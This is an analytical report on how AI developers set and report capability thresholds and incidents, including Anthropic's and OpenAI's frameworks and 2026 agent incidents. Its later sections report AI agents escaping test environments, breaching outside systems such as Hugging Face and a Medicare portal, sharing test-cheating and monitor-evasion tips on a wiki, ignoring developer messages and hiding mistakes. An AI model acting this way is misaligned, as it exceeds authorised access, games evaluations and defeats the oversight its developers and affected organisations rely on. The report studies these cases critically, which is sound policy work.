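Unlike a mistake, such as a bolt that a mechanic leaves loose, an ability that crosses a capability threshold may be valuable. A model that can find flaws in software can help customers protect their own systems. A developer may therefore want to advertise an ability while denying that it is dangerous.

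Anthropic's thresholds also have no fixed pass mark. In Version 3.4, Anthropic wrote that it could not yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold. Its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, show how much this leaves to judgement. Participants worked on one of two scenarios, and 27 of 32 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed but wanted to know what higher score would have changed the decision.

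OpenAI's thresholds are also open to dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High level for cybersecurity vague and the Critical level extremely high. After the Hugging Face attack, an outside expert told Fortune (2026) that on a plain reading the models involved had reached Critical. OpenAI did not directly answer whether they had. Fortune noted that the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", which leaves room for argument.

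This vagueness changes the incentive to report. A missile officer who scored 89 had failed and could hide it only by cheating, but a developer with mixed results can deny that a model crossed a threshold without knowingly saying anything false. Outsiders would find it hard to prove the developer wrong, so p in the mechanic's decision is low.

Other developers set their thresholds differently in their 2025 frameworks. Google DeepMind set alert thresholds below its critical capability levels, so that it would do more testing and preparation before a model reached one of those levels. It reported that year that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for one cyber level but not the level itself. This system is closer to a graded result, because the consequences of an honest finding increase in steps. Meta planned to stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and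 the company could not reduce the risk. Meta would lose a lot by stopping, and the word "uniquely" lets it avoid this by arguing that attackers could do the same harm with other tools.

xAI set numerical limits. Its framework of August 2025 required models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, and to lie in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty called MASK. With a fixed number, a developer can't argue about whether a given result is a pass. But it can still influence the result. If a test has 200 restricted queries, a model that answers 9 passes and one that answers 10 fails, so a developer with a narrow failure might reword its instructions to the model and run the test again. The limit for lying also shows that a numerical threshold can be very far from a zero-defect standard.

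### Pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the implied promise to pause if safeguards were not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on it, explained his reasons in a post, writing for himself and not for the company. The post is the most direct testimony on how a threshold affects the people who assess a model when declaring it crossed would hurt the developer.

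According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross two higher thresholds within two years, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the other for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. Staff generally understood that the old policy would then require them to protect the models from state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar.

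The staff knew that declaring either threshold crossed could severely damage the company, and Karnofsky thought it would do the public little good. He felt there was enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough.

He did not report any concealment or falsification, say that anyone had ordered a particular result, or give an example of an assessment that had changed under pressure. He wrote that he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but elsewhere in the post he wrote that the old policy had been distorting the company's work on risk assessment every day. Both statements can be true if the pressure affected what staff worked on and how they argued, but not their final decisions.

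Karnofsky was also concerned about the regular reports on its models' risks that Anthropic was about to start publishing. He expected that, under the old policy, the people writing them would constantly have to argue either that a model was below the thresholds or that its safeguards met the requirements. Anthropic never wrote these reports under that policy, so his prediction was not tested.

He had been pushing for the new policy for about a year, which gave him a reason to stress the faults of the old one. But his account is also unflattering to his employer, because it gives outsiders a reason to doubt the employer's earlier assessments. His account is good evidence that at least one senior person felt the pressure, but it can't show how many colleagues did.

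Karnofsky objected to requirements that Anthropic had no realistic way to meet. The Army's company commanders faced a similar problem, because they had more mandatory training than days to do it in. Karnofsky did not object to demanding standards in general, and he credited the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to misuse for weapons, an ambitious goal that turned out to be achievable.

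### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic (2026) put more emphasis on uncertainty when it announced the new policy. It had found the thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected, and described a "zone of ambiguity" in which a developer can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But a model that passes such tests may still give little help to someone trying to build a weapon in a laboratory.

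Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. The trial is still some evidence that Anthropic wasn't trying to avoid bad news, because a company that was could have settled for the quick tests.

Anthropic also doubted that any company could meet the highest standards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described its top level of security for AI models as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

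Williams and Freund described three choices Anthropic had if it could not build the required safeguards in time. It could keep its promise and pause, which would put it behind its competitors. It could keep the promise but use an escape clause, which let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. That would have given it a reason to claim that its models added little risk, even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which Williams and Freund thought was the best choice. They also wrote that the old rules had given Anthropic an incentive not to declare higher thresholds crossed, but they were summarising the company's argument and had no separate evidence for it.

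### Whether the argument was an excuse

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Critics replied to Karnofsky that breaking this commitment was meant to have consequences, because a promise that a company can drop when it becomes burdensome won't restrain the company. Some said they had trusted Anthropic because its employees had described the policy as binding.

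They also had little sympathy for the complaint about ambiguity, because Anthropic had written the thresholds itself. They thought the company should have used its uncertainty to raise the alarm and press for regulation rather than to loosen its policy.

In the formal models, closer inspection can also make reports more honest, which suggests another objection. Anthropic could have kept the promise and let an independent body, rather than the staff who felt the pressure, decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. But this would not have made state-proof security any more achievable, and Anthropic argued that few organisations were ready to do such reviews.

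The escape clause weakens both sides' arguments because it made the old promise less binding than many critics believed and a pause less certain than Karnofsky's account of the pressure implies. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If its staff thought so too, they mainly feared the embarrassment of invoking the clause.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but weakened some of its plans. It made security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves a recommendation for the whole industry, and would not commit to following it alone. It also removed a lower threshold, for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Under the old policy, crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in detail how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. An incentive to hide bad news is a reason to make penalties rise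 more gradually, but removing this threshold did the opposite. Anthropic later acknowledged in Version 3.4 that adding earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards might be sensible.

The incentive problem was probably real, and the solution was also convenient for Anthropic. Some critics accepted that announcing the change early was at least better than quietly breaking the promise later.

### Reporting a risk without triggering a penalty

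Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers Anthropic's public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk. It describes what the models can do, how they might cause harm and what protections are in place, then estimates the overall risk. The company must also explain why it decided to go ahead.

Suppose Anthropic's assessors conclude there is a 30 percent chance that a model has crossed a threshold. Under the old policy, they had to turn this into a yes or no, and a yes could stop development. In a Risk Report, they can publish the 30 percent and their reasons. This lowers L, much as a non-jeopardy assessment does for a pilot. L doesn't fall to zero, because the report could still worry customers and regulators.

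The reports rely heavily on Anthropic's own judgement. Williams and Freund note that the company sets its own safety goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to redact. The new policy originally required an outside review only if a model was extremely capable and Anthropic had redacted a lot.

The August 2026 report shows both the value and the limits of this approach. It had to address Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which a developer crosses if AI systems double the pace of AI progress, so that two years' normal progress happens in one. In Anthropic's example, normal progress multiplies a measure of effective computing by 9 each year, so double the pace would multiply it by 81. The doubling must also plausibly be due in large part to the automation of research, and not to extra staff or computers.

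Anthropic told the public that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR read the unredacted report and calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the example above, a factor of 1.97 would multiply effective computing by about 76 a year instead of 81. The public statement was true, but readers could not tell whether the factor was 1.2 or 1.97. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration.

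A result just short of the line should get extra scrutiny, since students in the laboratory experiments lied most often after narrow misses. In this case, METR's scrutiny gave Anthropic some support. METR found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, but most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

Anthropic gave METR this access voluntarily, and METR's criticism became public. But METR could not publish everything it had seen. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up.

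Anthropic had also changed the threshold before publishing the report. In February, the baseline was the rate of AI progress from 2018 to 2024. By July, the pace had to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it had seen without such help. If progress had averaged 10 points a year from 2018 to 2024 and the fastest sustained rate was 13, the threshold would have risen from 20 to 26. The change is reasonable because a fast period that AI did not cause is weak evidence of automation. However, a company that can change a threshold as it gets close to crossing it needs to explain the change very clearly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does at least list this change, and one to the threshold for novel weapons, near the beginning.

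### Declarations made without proof

Developers have also declared thresholds crossed, or said they might be, when they could have kept quiet:

| Date | Developer and risk | What the developer concluded | What accompanied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, chemical and biological weapons | It could no longer show that the risk was low | Stronger safeguards, and the model went on sale |
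| August 2026 | OpenAI, cyberattacks | It could not rule out the Critical level for Astra | Paused training and closer monitoring |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, automated AI research | It had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models | Planned safeguards, with no required pause |

In the first case, Anthropic applied a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 to a new model. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A developer that waited for overwhelming proof before declaring a threshold crossed would not have applied the safeguards.

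As a precaution, OpenAI also treated ChatGPT agent as High for biological and chemical risks in July 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. It released both products with added safeguards.

Developers lost relatively little by making these declarations. Anthropic wrote that it had put its Level 3 safeguards in place "at reasonable costs", and none of the three decisions stopped a product. Suppose a developer expects to lose 50 if it releases a dangerous model without safeguards, and nothing if the model is harmless. If the safeguards cost 5, it gains from declaring the threshold crossed once it thinks the model has more than a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. If they cost 40, it gains only above 80 percent. If declaring means a pause that loses it 100, it never gains, even when it is certain the model is dangerous. A developer's effective threshold, like an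 officer's effective pass mark, may therefore depend on the consequences of being on the wrong side of it.

However, an honest developer could produce the same pattern. Safety frameworks are meant partly to make companies build safeguards before they need them. If a company does this, its safeguards will usually be ready, and mostly paid for, by the time a model crosses the threshold. An outside reviewer would need the results for earlier models to tell an honest developer from one that put off the declaration because of cost. If a company had similar evidence about two successive models, but declared the threshold crossed only for the second, once the safeguards were ready, cost would be the likelier explanation.

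### The costlier cases of 2026

OpenAI's Astra is a harder test because the declaration came with delays and extra computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported preliminary evidence that the unreleased model might be Critical. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. New monitoring of its most capable models in training added about 20 percent to the computing required, so a 100-day run would take roughly 20 days longer on the same machines.

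OpenAI cited both the threshold and the Hugging Face attack, which other models had carried out, as reasons for these measures. The attack had also made silence riskier, because outsiders were already asking whether OpenAI had passed its own limits. In the mechanic's decision, p had risen sharply. Still, OpenAI could have waited for firmer results on Astra, but it reported its doubts while the model was unreleased.

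OpenAI formally named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity on 1 September and began a limited release two days later. It planned to let only a small group of testers use the model's full cyber abilities. OpenAI had disclosed weeks earlier that the model might be Critical, but it made the formal decision when it was ready to sell the model with restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting its framework. Both OpenAI and Anthropic revised their rules as their models approached the most demanding levels. That may be sensible, since they knew much more by then than when they first wrote the rules, but it also means that the original rules did not firmly bind either company.

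Anthropic's declaration in November is the closest there is to a test of Karnofsky's argument. Less than nine months after dropping the implied promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it had met its current threshold for the acceleration of AI research, one of the two subjects on which Karnofsky had described pressure not to declare a threshold crossed. It relied on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, without waiting for proof from current ones. This fits the prediction that people report more honestly when L falls. But nobody knows what Anthropic would have concluded under the old rules, and its models had also become much more capable in the meantime.

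What Anthropic stands to lose by this declaration is still uncertain, because the company said it was evaluating the implications. Version 3.4 calls for ambitious security research, detailed records of AI development, tests of how the company's models behave, and regular reports with outside review. It also calls for an internal method that finds ways around the company's safeguards better than its public reward programme does. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met a version of this last goal on 6 October, for its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons, so it had done some of the required work five weeks before it announced that it had met the threshold.

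Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public. It made the declaration on 10 November in an amendment to its prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that trading was due to begin on 19 November. A company that hides a known risk from investors may face lawsuits, so the share sale gave Anthropic a new reason to be open. Some investors may also have welcomed the news that AI was speeding up the company's research.

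In its assessment of Mythos 5.2, published one day before the amendment, Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. This is compatible with the amendment, which concerns the company's overall progress rather than a single model. But thezvi thought Anthropic could not be confident even about the single model, because METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

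Anthropic has made other expensive decisions that no threshold required. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei answered a critic by listing several, including a delay to an earlier Mythos model and very aggressive filtering of biological questions. thezvi, who often criticises the company, agreed that they had come at substantial cost. They are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, which would mean a higher H in the mechanic's decision. But a company that delays a model voluntarily can choose when to end the delay, whereas the old policy would have required Anthropic to wait until the safeguards were ready.

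## What AI developers have disclosed about failed tests and incidents

AI developers publish many of their bad results, though they have reasons to hide them. The best measurements of selective publication come from chatbot rankings, which companies use to market their models. These rankings show what can happen when a developer runs a test many times and chooses which result to publish, although they are not safety tests.

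### Publishing the best of many scores

On the website Chatbot Arena, users ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, uses the votes to give each model a score similar to a chess rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some developers could test many unreleased versions of a model in private and publish a score only for the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025, while academic laboratories tested none in that period.

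Suppose a developer submits ten identical versions with a true score of 1,200, and luck in the voting typically moves each measured score by 10 points. The highest measured score will average about 1,215, or about 1,220 with 27 versions.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site with two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four rival models scored between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that such a gap is within the normal margin of error. This is correct, since each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way, but a developer who can publish the higher of two scores benefits from that error.

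The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues' simulations are inconsistent, showing a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena replies that Singh and colleagues chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. In its own analysis, LMArena found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and this gain shrinks towards zero as users cast new votes on the released model.

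New votes remove the effect of luck, but if the versions really differ, the developer keeps the advantage of having picked the one voters like most. LMArena considers this a benefit, because it helps companies find their best model. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed with the site's response, since the public never sees the scores of the rejected versions and so learns less about how well a company builds models.

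The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. LMArena published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and says any developer may use it. Singh and colleagues believe that only some developers knew they could submit many versions. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the site, and they began the study after noticing that the site seemed to show one of their models less often than its rivals. They wanted LMArena to publish every result permanently. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena agreed only to mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes.

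A developer trying to avoid costly safeguards would publish its least alarming safety test result. Suppose a model's true rate of answering restricted queries is 6 percent, above xAI's limit of 1 in 20. It would pass a 200-query test by luck 23 percent of the time. If the developer ran five such tests with new queries and published only the best result, the model would pass 74 percent of the time. Singh and colleagues have no data on safety tests, so their study does not show that any developer has done this.

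### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, several developers' models got into computer systems that belonged to other organisations. The dates of the best-documented cases show how long each company waited to report what it knew:

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told those affected | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | About 20 July, but Hugging Face had already found the attack | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI named its models on 21 July |
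| OpenAI, German wiki | From May | Some weeks before September | Unclear | Reuters reported it in early September, before OpenAI did |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | The Australian prime minister announced it in late September |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Unclear | Unclear | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July |

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack quickly once it knew that its models were responsible. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, it learned this only when it contacted Hugging Face about revoking credentials, which Hugging Face had already done. OpenAI (2026) published preliminary findings on 21 July and added a week later that the models had also used accounts on four other online services. Such early reports will contain gaps, but they let other organisations check their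 systems sooner.

OpenAI took much longer to notice the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, or failed to act on them. CyberScoop reports that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged more than two months earlier. Both reports rely on the account OpenAI published in August.

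The second incident involved DseWiki, a German website for programmers that anyone can edit. OpenAI's agents used it as a message board, where they shared ways to cheat on OpenAI's tests and hide what they were doing. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), so thousands of new ones were easy to notice. The Nightingale Collective, a group of outside researchers, found the edits in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents.

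In the third case, an OpenAI agent breached a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing its models' past activity after the Hugging Face attack. Air Force investigators had likewise discovered the cheating at Malmstrom while looking into something else. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents released to the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September. The agent had retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

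Less is known about other developers. Anadolu Agency, a Turkish news service, reports that three of Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI all disclosed incidents months after they happened, but it gives no dates. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, from the Ukrainian regional news site bzh.life, claims that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test in May. This claim needs better evidence, because the article gives it only two sentences, names no source, and describes the case as the first of its kind, although Anadolu dates some of Anthropic's breaches to April.

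### Late reports and hidden ones

Until a company reports an incident, outsiders cannot tell whether it is delaying the report or concealing the incident permanently. Once the report arrives, it helps to know whether the company disclosed the incident before anyone else found out, and what it did when people asked about it.

OpenAI appears to have delayed reporting the Medicare breach. It told the agency before the press or the Australian government had discovered the breach. But it had waited about four weeks after recording it, because it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, later said that the review had covered 50 petabytes of data but accepted that the company should have been much faster, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call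 for AI incident transparency*.

OpenAI also chose a poor way to report the breach, writing to a public inbox for security tips, which agency staff checked once a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays Guardian reporting, says Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach. OpenAI had recorded it by then, but nobody has shown that Altman knew.

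The Australian government was responsible for some of the remaining delay. Staff took five days to confirm the security flaw, initially rated its impact as low, and told the prime minister's office nine days after the email. The agency's security chief also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. An affected organisation may want silence as much as the developer does, at least until it has fixed the flaw.

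The wiki case comes closest to concealment. Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the incident for weeks. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they also said executives had pressed them to keep quiet. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Agents Hijacked A German Website Months Before Hugging Face Breach* describes the Reuters story somewhat differently, saying that some investigators wanted a wider inquiry but colleagues, including lawyers, opposed it. OpenAI said it was false that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, which does not rule out that others did.

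OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September, after Reuters had reported it, but did not say when it had learned of it. The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026) quotes the company as saying the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour. The lack of a standard may explain some hesitation about publishing, but it doesn't explain why, according to Congressman Pat Ryan, OpenAI refused to answer when he and a colleague asked whether it knew of any cases similar to the Hugging Face attack.

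OpenAI may have been more open with regulators than with the public. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki from the company but would not say when. If the report arrived before the Reuters story, OpenAI had told at least one authority about the incident while keeping it from the public. A later date would strengthen the case that OpenAI concealed it.

Outsiders were also the first to report a later case. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026), a German-language blog post, reports that on 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, described agents that had edited its wikis and sent its servers millions of requests. Wikimedia attributed the agents to OpenAI. OpenAI may have failed to notice what its own software was doing, in which case it was not concealing the activity.

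### OpenAI's rules for its own disclosures

On 16 September, OpenAI published a procedure for disclosing misalignment, which here means behaviour its models' developers and users did not intend. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how it works:

1. Any employee can flag a suspected incident to the safety and alignment teams.
2. The teams decide how much investigation it needs.
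3. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve.
4. Complex cases take longer, with no fixed deadline.
5. Employees who want to disclose an incident but are overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

The deadlines would be a big improvement for simple cases. OpenAI published six incidents along with the procedure, and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists when the company discovered them. OpenAI found one on 9 August, one on 9 July and at least three on 25 May, so it took 38 to 114 days to publish these five.

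However, cases that involve other organisations will generally go on the track without a deadline. The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches would both have gone on it. Organisations affected by such a breach need information most urgently, because they may have a fault to repair. OpenAI says it may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, and Lehane promised to contact affected bodies in Singapore as soon as the company is confident that an incident has occurred, a judgement OpenAI would make itself.

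OpenAI also decides what to publish, as Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* notes. The final appeal is to the company's own leaders, which is of little use to an employee who believes those leaders want an incident kept quiet. When OpenAI's review of past activity finds a breach, the affected organisation decides whether OpenAI names it publicly. This could encourage victims to cooperate, but it also makes incidents harder for outsiders to check.

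### Publishing bad news voluntarily

Developers have published some unflattering findings that outsiders would have struggled to discover. In September, OpenAI disclosed six incidents, including cases in which models hid mistakes and invented missing data during training. One unreleased model had written itself instructions to ignore messages from developers.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases that the evaluation organisation found in public documents. Anthropic had described 21 of them in its system cards, the reports on testing and safety that developers publish with new models. The other three came from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may account for most of the cases because it publishes more, like the more open hospital units in Edmondson's study, so these figures are a poor basis for ranking developers by how their models behave.

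Companies anonymously shared two more cases with METR. This suggests that some developers will disclose more if nobody can connect the incident to them, much as pilots reported more readily to NASA than to the FAA. Two cases are too few to estimate how much anonymity increases disclosure.

OpenAI has also accepted a commercial loss after a bad test result. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The public learned of this from a newspaper, so the decision is better evidence that OpenAI acted on its test results than that it disclosed them voluntarily.

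Anthropic disclosed its three breaches nine days after OpenAI named its own models in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI's admission may have led Anthropic to search its own records. It also made disclosure easier, because the second company to report a problem attracts less blame than the first. Google has apparently disclosed nothing similar. Its models may have done nothing comparable, it may not have searched as thoroughly, or it may have found something and not published it.

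### What the law requires

Three laws require large AI developers to report certain incidents:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

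Nolan gives the European deadlines as 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents. These figures come from a voluntary code of practice that fills in the details of the Act. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its procedures align with the code and the Californian law.

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover events like the wiki case. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did try to hide from human monitors, so lawyers could dispute whether this clause applied.

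SB 53 penalizes developers for failing to report an incident, making false statements about catastrophic risk, or violating their own safety frameworks, but not merely for having an incident. The penalty for violating a framework gives a developer a reason not to report an incident, because an honest report might reveal a violation. It also gives developers a reason to write frameworks that are hard to violate.

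Under the European Act, regulators can punish a company both for failing to report an incident and for the failure that caused it. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to protect their systems adequately, so a report could lead regulators to a separate violation. Neither SB 53 nor the European Act guarantees a lower fine to a company that reports itself, so companies lack the kind of protection that pilots get when they report to NASA.

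The maximum fines also differ greatly. Suppose a developer expects to lose $20 million in sales if it reports an incident, and there is a 30 percent chance that someone else will reveal it. Under California's maximum fine of $1 million, the expected fine for staying silent is $300,000, which alone would hardly persuade the developer to report. If the developer has an annual turnover of $20 billion, the European maximum is $600 million and the expected fine is $180 million. The damage to the developer's reputation if someone exposed the incident may well matter more to it than the Californian fine.

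Companies that fear embarrassment may report more incidents if their reports are kept confidential. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, and European officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The fall in Danish aviation reports after 1997 suggests that confidentiality can strongly affect reporting. But it also means the public may never hear about an incident that regulators know well.

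Employees may report problems that their company does not disclose. SB 53 forbids large developers from retaliating against staff responsible for safety who report a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires these developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns. European law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and New York has a general whistleblower law. The OpenAI employees in the wiki case went to a newspaper. These laws generally protect people who report to managers or the authorities, and someone who speaks to the press first may lose that protection.

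Ordinary criminal law also applies. An Australian taskforce is considering whether OpenAI broke the law in the Medicare case, although government sources thought this unlikely, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, a summary of Australian news reports. A prosecution would be for the breach, but other developers might conclude that OpenAI would have been better off saying nothing. Australia could reduce that risk by treating prompt reporting as a reason for leniency. It plans to pass new AI safety legislation in early 2027, with tougher penalties and stricter reporting rules.

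### Evaluators from outside the company

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to investigate. They published a 91-page report, much longer than OpenAI's own. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. They spent a few days in its offices, and their work did not cover a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July.

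Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said that groups like METR need the companies' goodwill to keep their access, which may make them cautious. METR still published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, and it later criticised Anthropic's redactions. Dependence on access therefore does not prevent all criticism, but outsiders cannot see which criticisms evaluators chose not to make.

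In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies give outsiders a more permanent role by hosting embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company but answer to someone else. He committed Anthropic to this, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator could see test results as they arrive, before anyone decides which to publish. That would address selective publication much better than reviewing a finished report, provided the company cannot remove an evaluator who finds something awkward.

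Six technology companies also signed a White House accord on 29 September that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as a plan for the companies to police themselves. The accord has no legal force, and a developer that breaks it faces no fine. Financial auditors have a similar conflict of interest because the companies they audit pay them, but a company listed on a stock exchange must have an auditor.

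The United States and Britain have arrangements to test models before release. Singapore has an agreement with Anthropic to exchange information on evaluation and incident response, but does not get access to unreleased models.

### Whether anyone has falsified a safety evaluation

None of these incidents involved a developer recording a safety result it knew to be false, whereas TEPCO and the foundry worker who tested submarine steel both falsified results. The employees who spoke to Reuters accused OpenAI of keeping quiet about an incident, not of inventing test results.

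The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that AI developers have not falsified safety test results. TEPCO's false records stayed hidden for about a decade, and the foundry's for three decades. Developers have published safety evaluations of this kind for only a few years, and outsiders rarely see the original data. Vague thresholds also leave developers little need to falsify results.

A developer can also report a false safety result in good faith if it doesn't notice that its model cheated. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models were looking for the answers to a test of their cyber abilities, and on the German wiki they exchanged advice on how to cheat. METR found more than 100 solutions in its own work that it judged to be cheating. Copied answers in a test of dangerous abilities would make a model look more dangerous than it is, while hidden misconduct in a test of whether it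 follows instructions would make it look safer.

Governments that test the same models could help detect both problems. If a developer reported that its model completed 10 percent of a set of cyberattack tasks, and government testers found that it completed 40 percent, the testers might simply have been better at drawing out the model's abilities. But if one developer's results were consistently lower than the government's, and other developers' were not, investigators would have good reason to ask for the original records. Dallas-Fort Worth's share of misclassified errors stood out in much the same way when compared with similar facilities.
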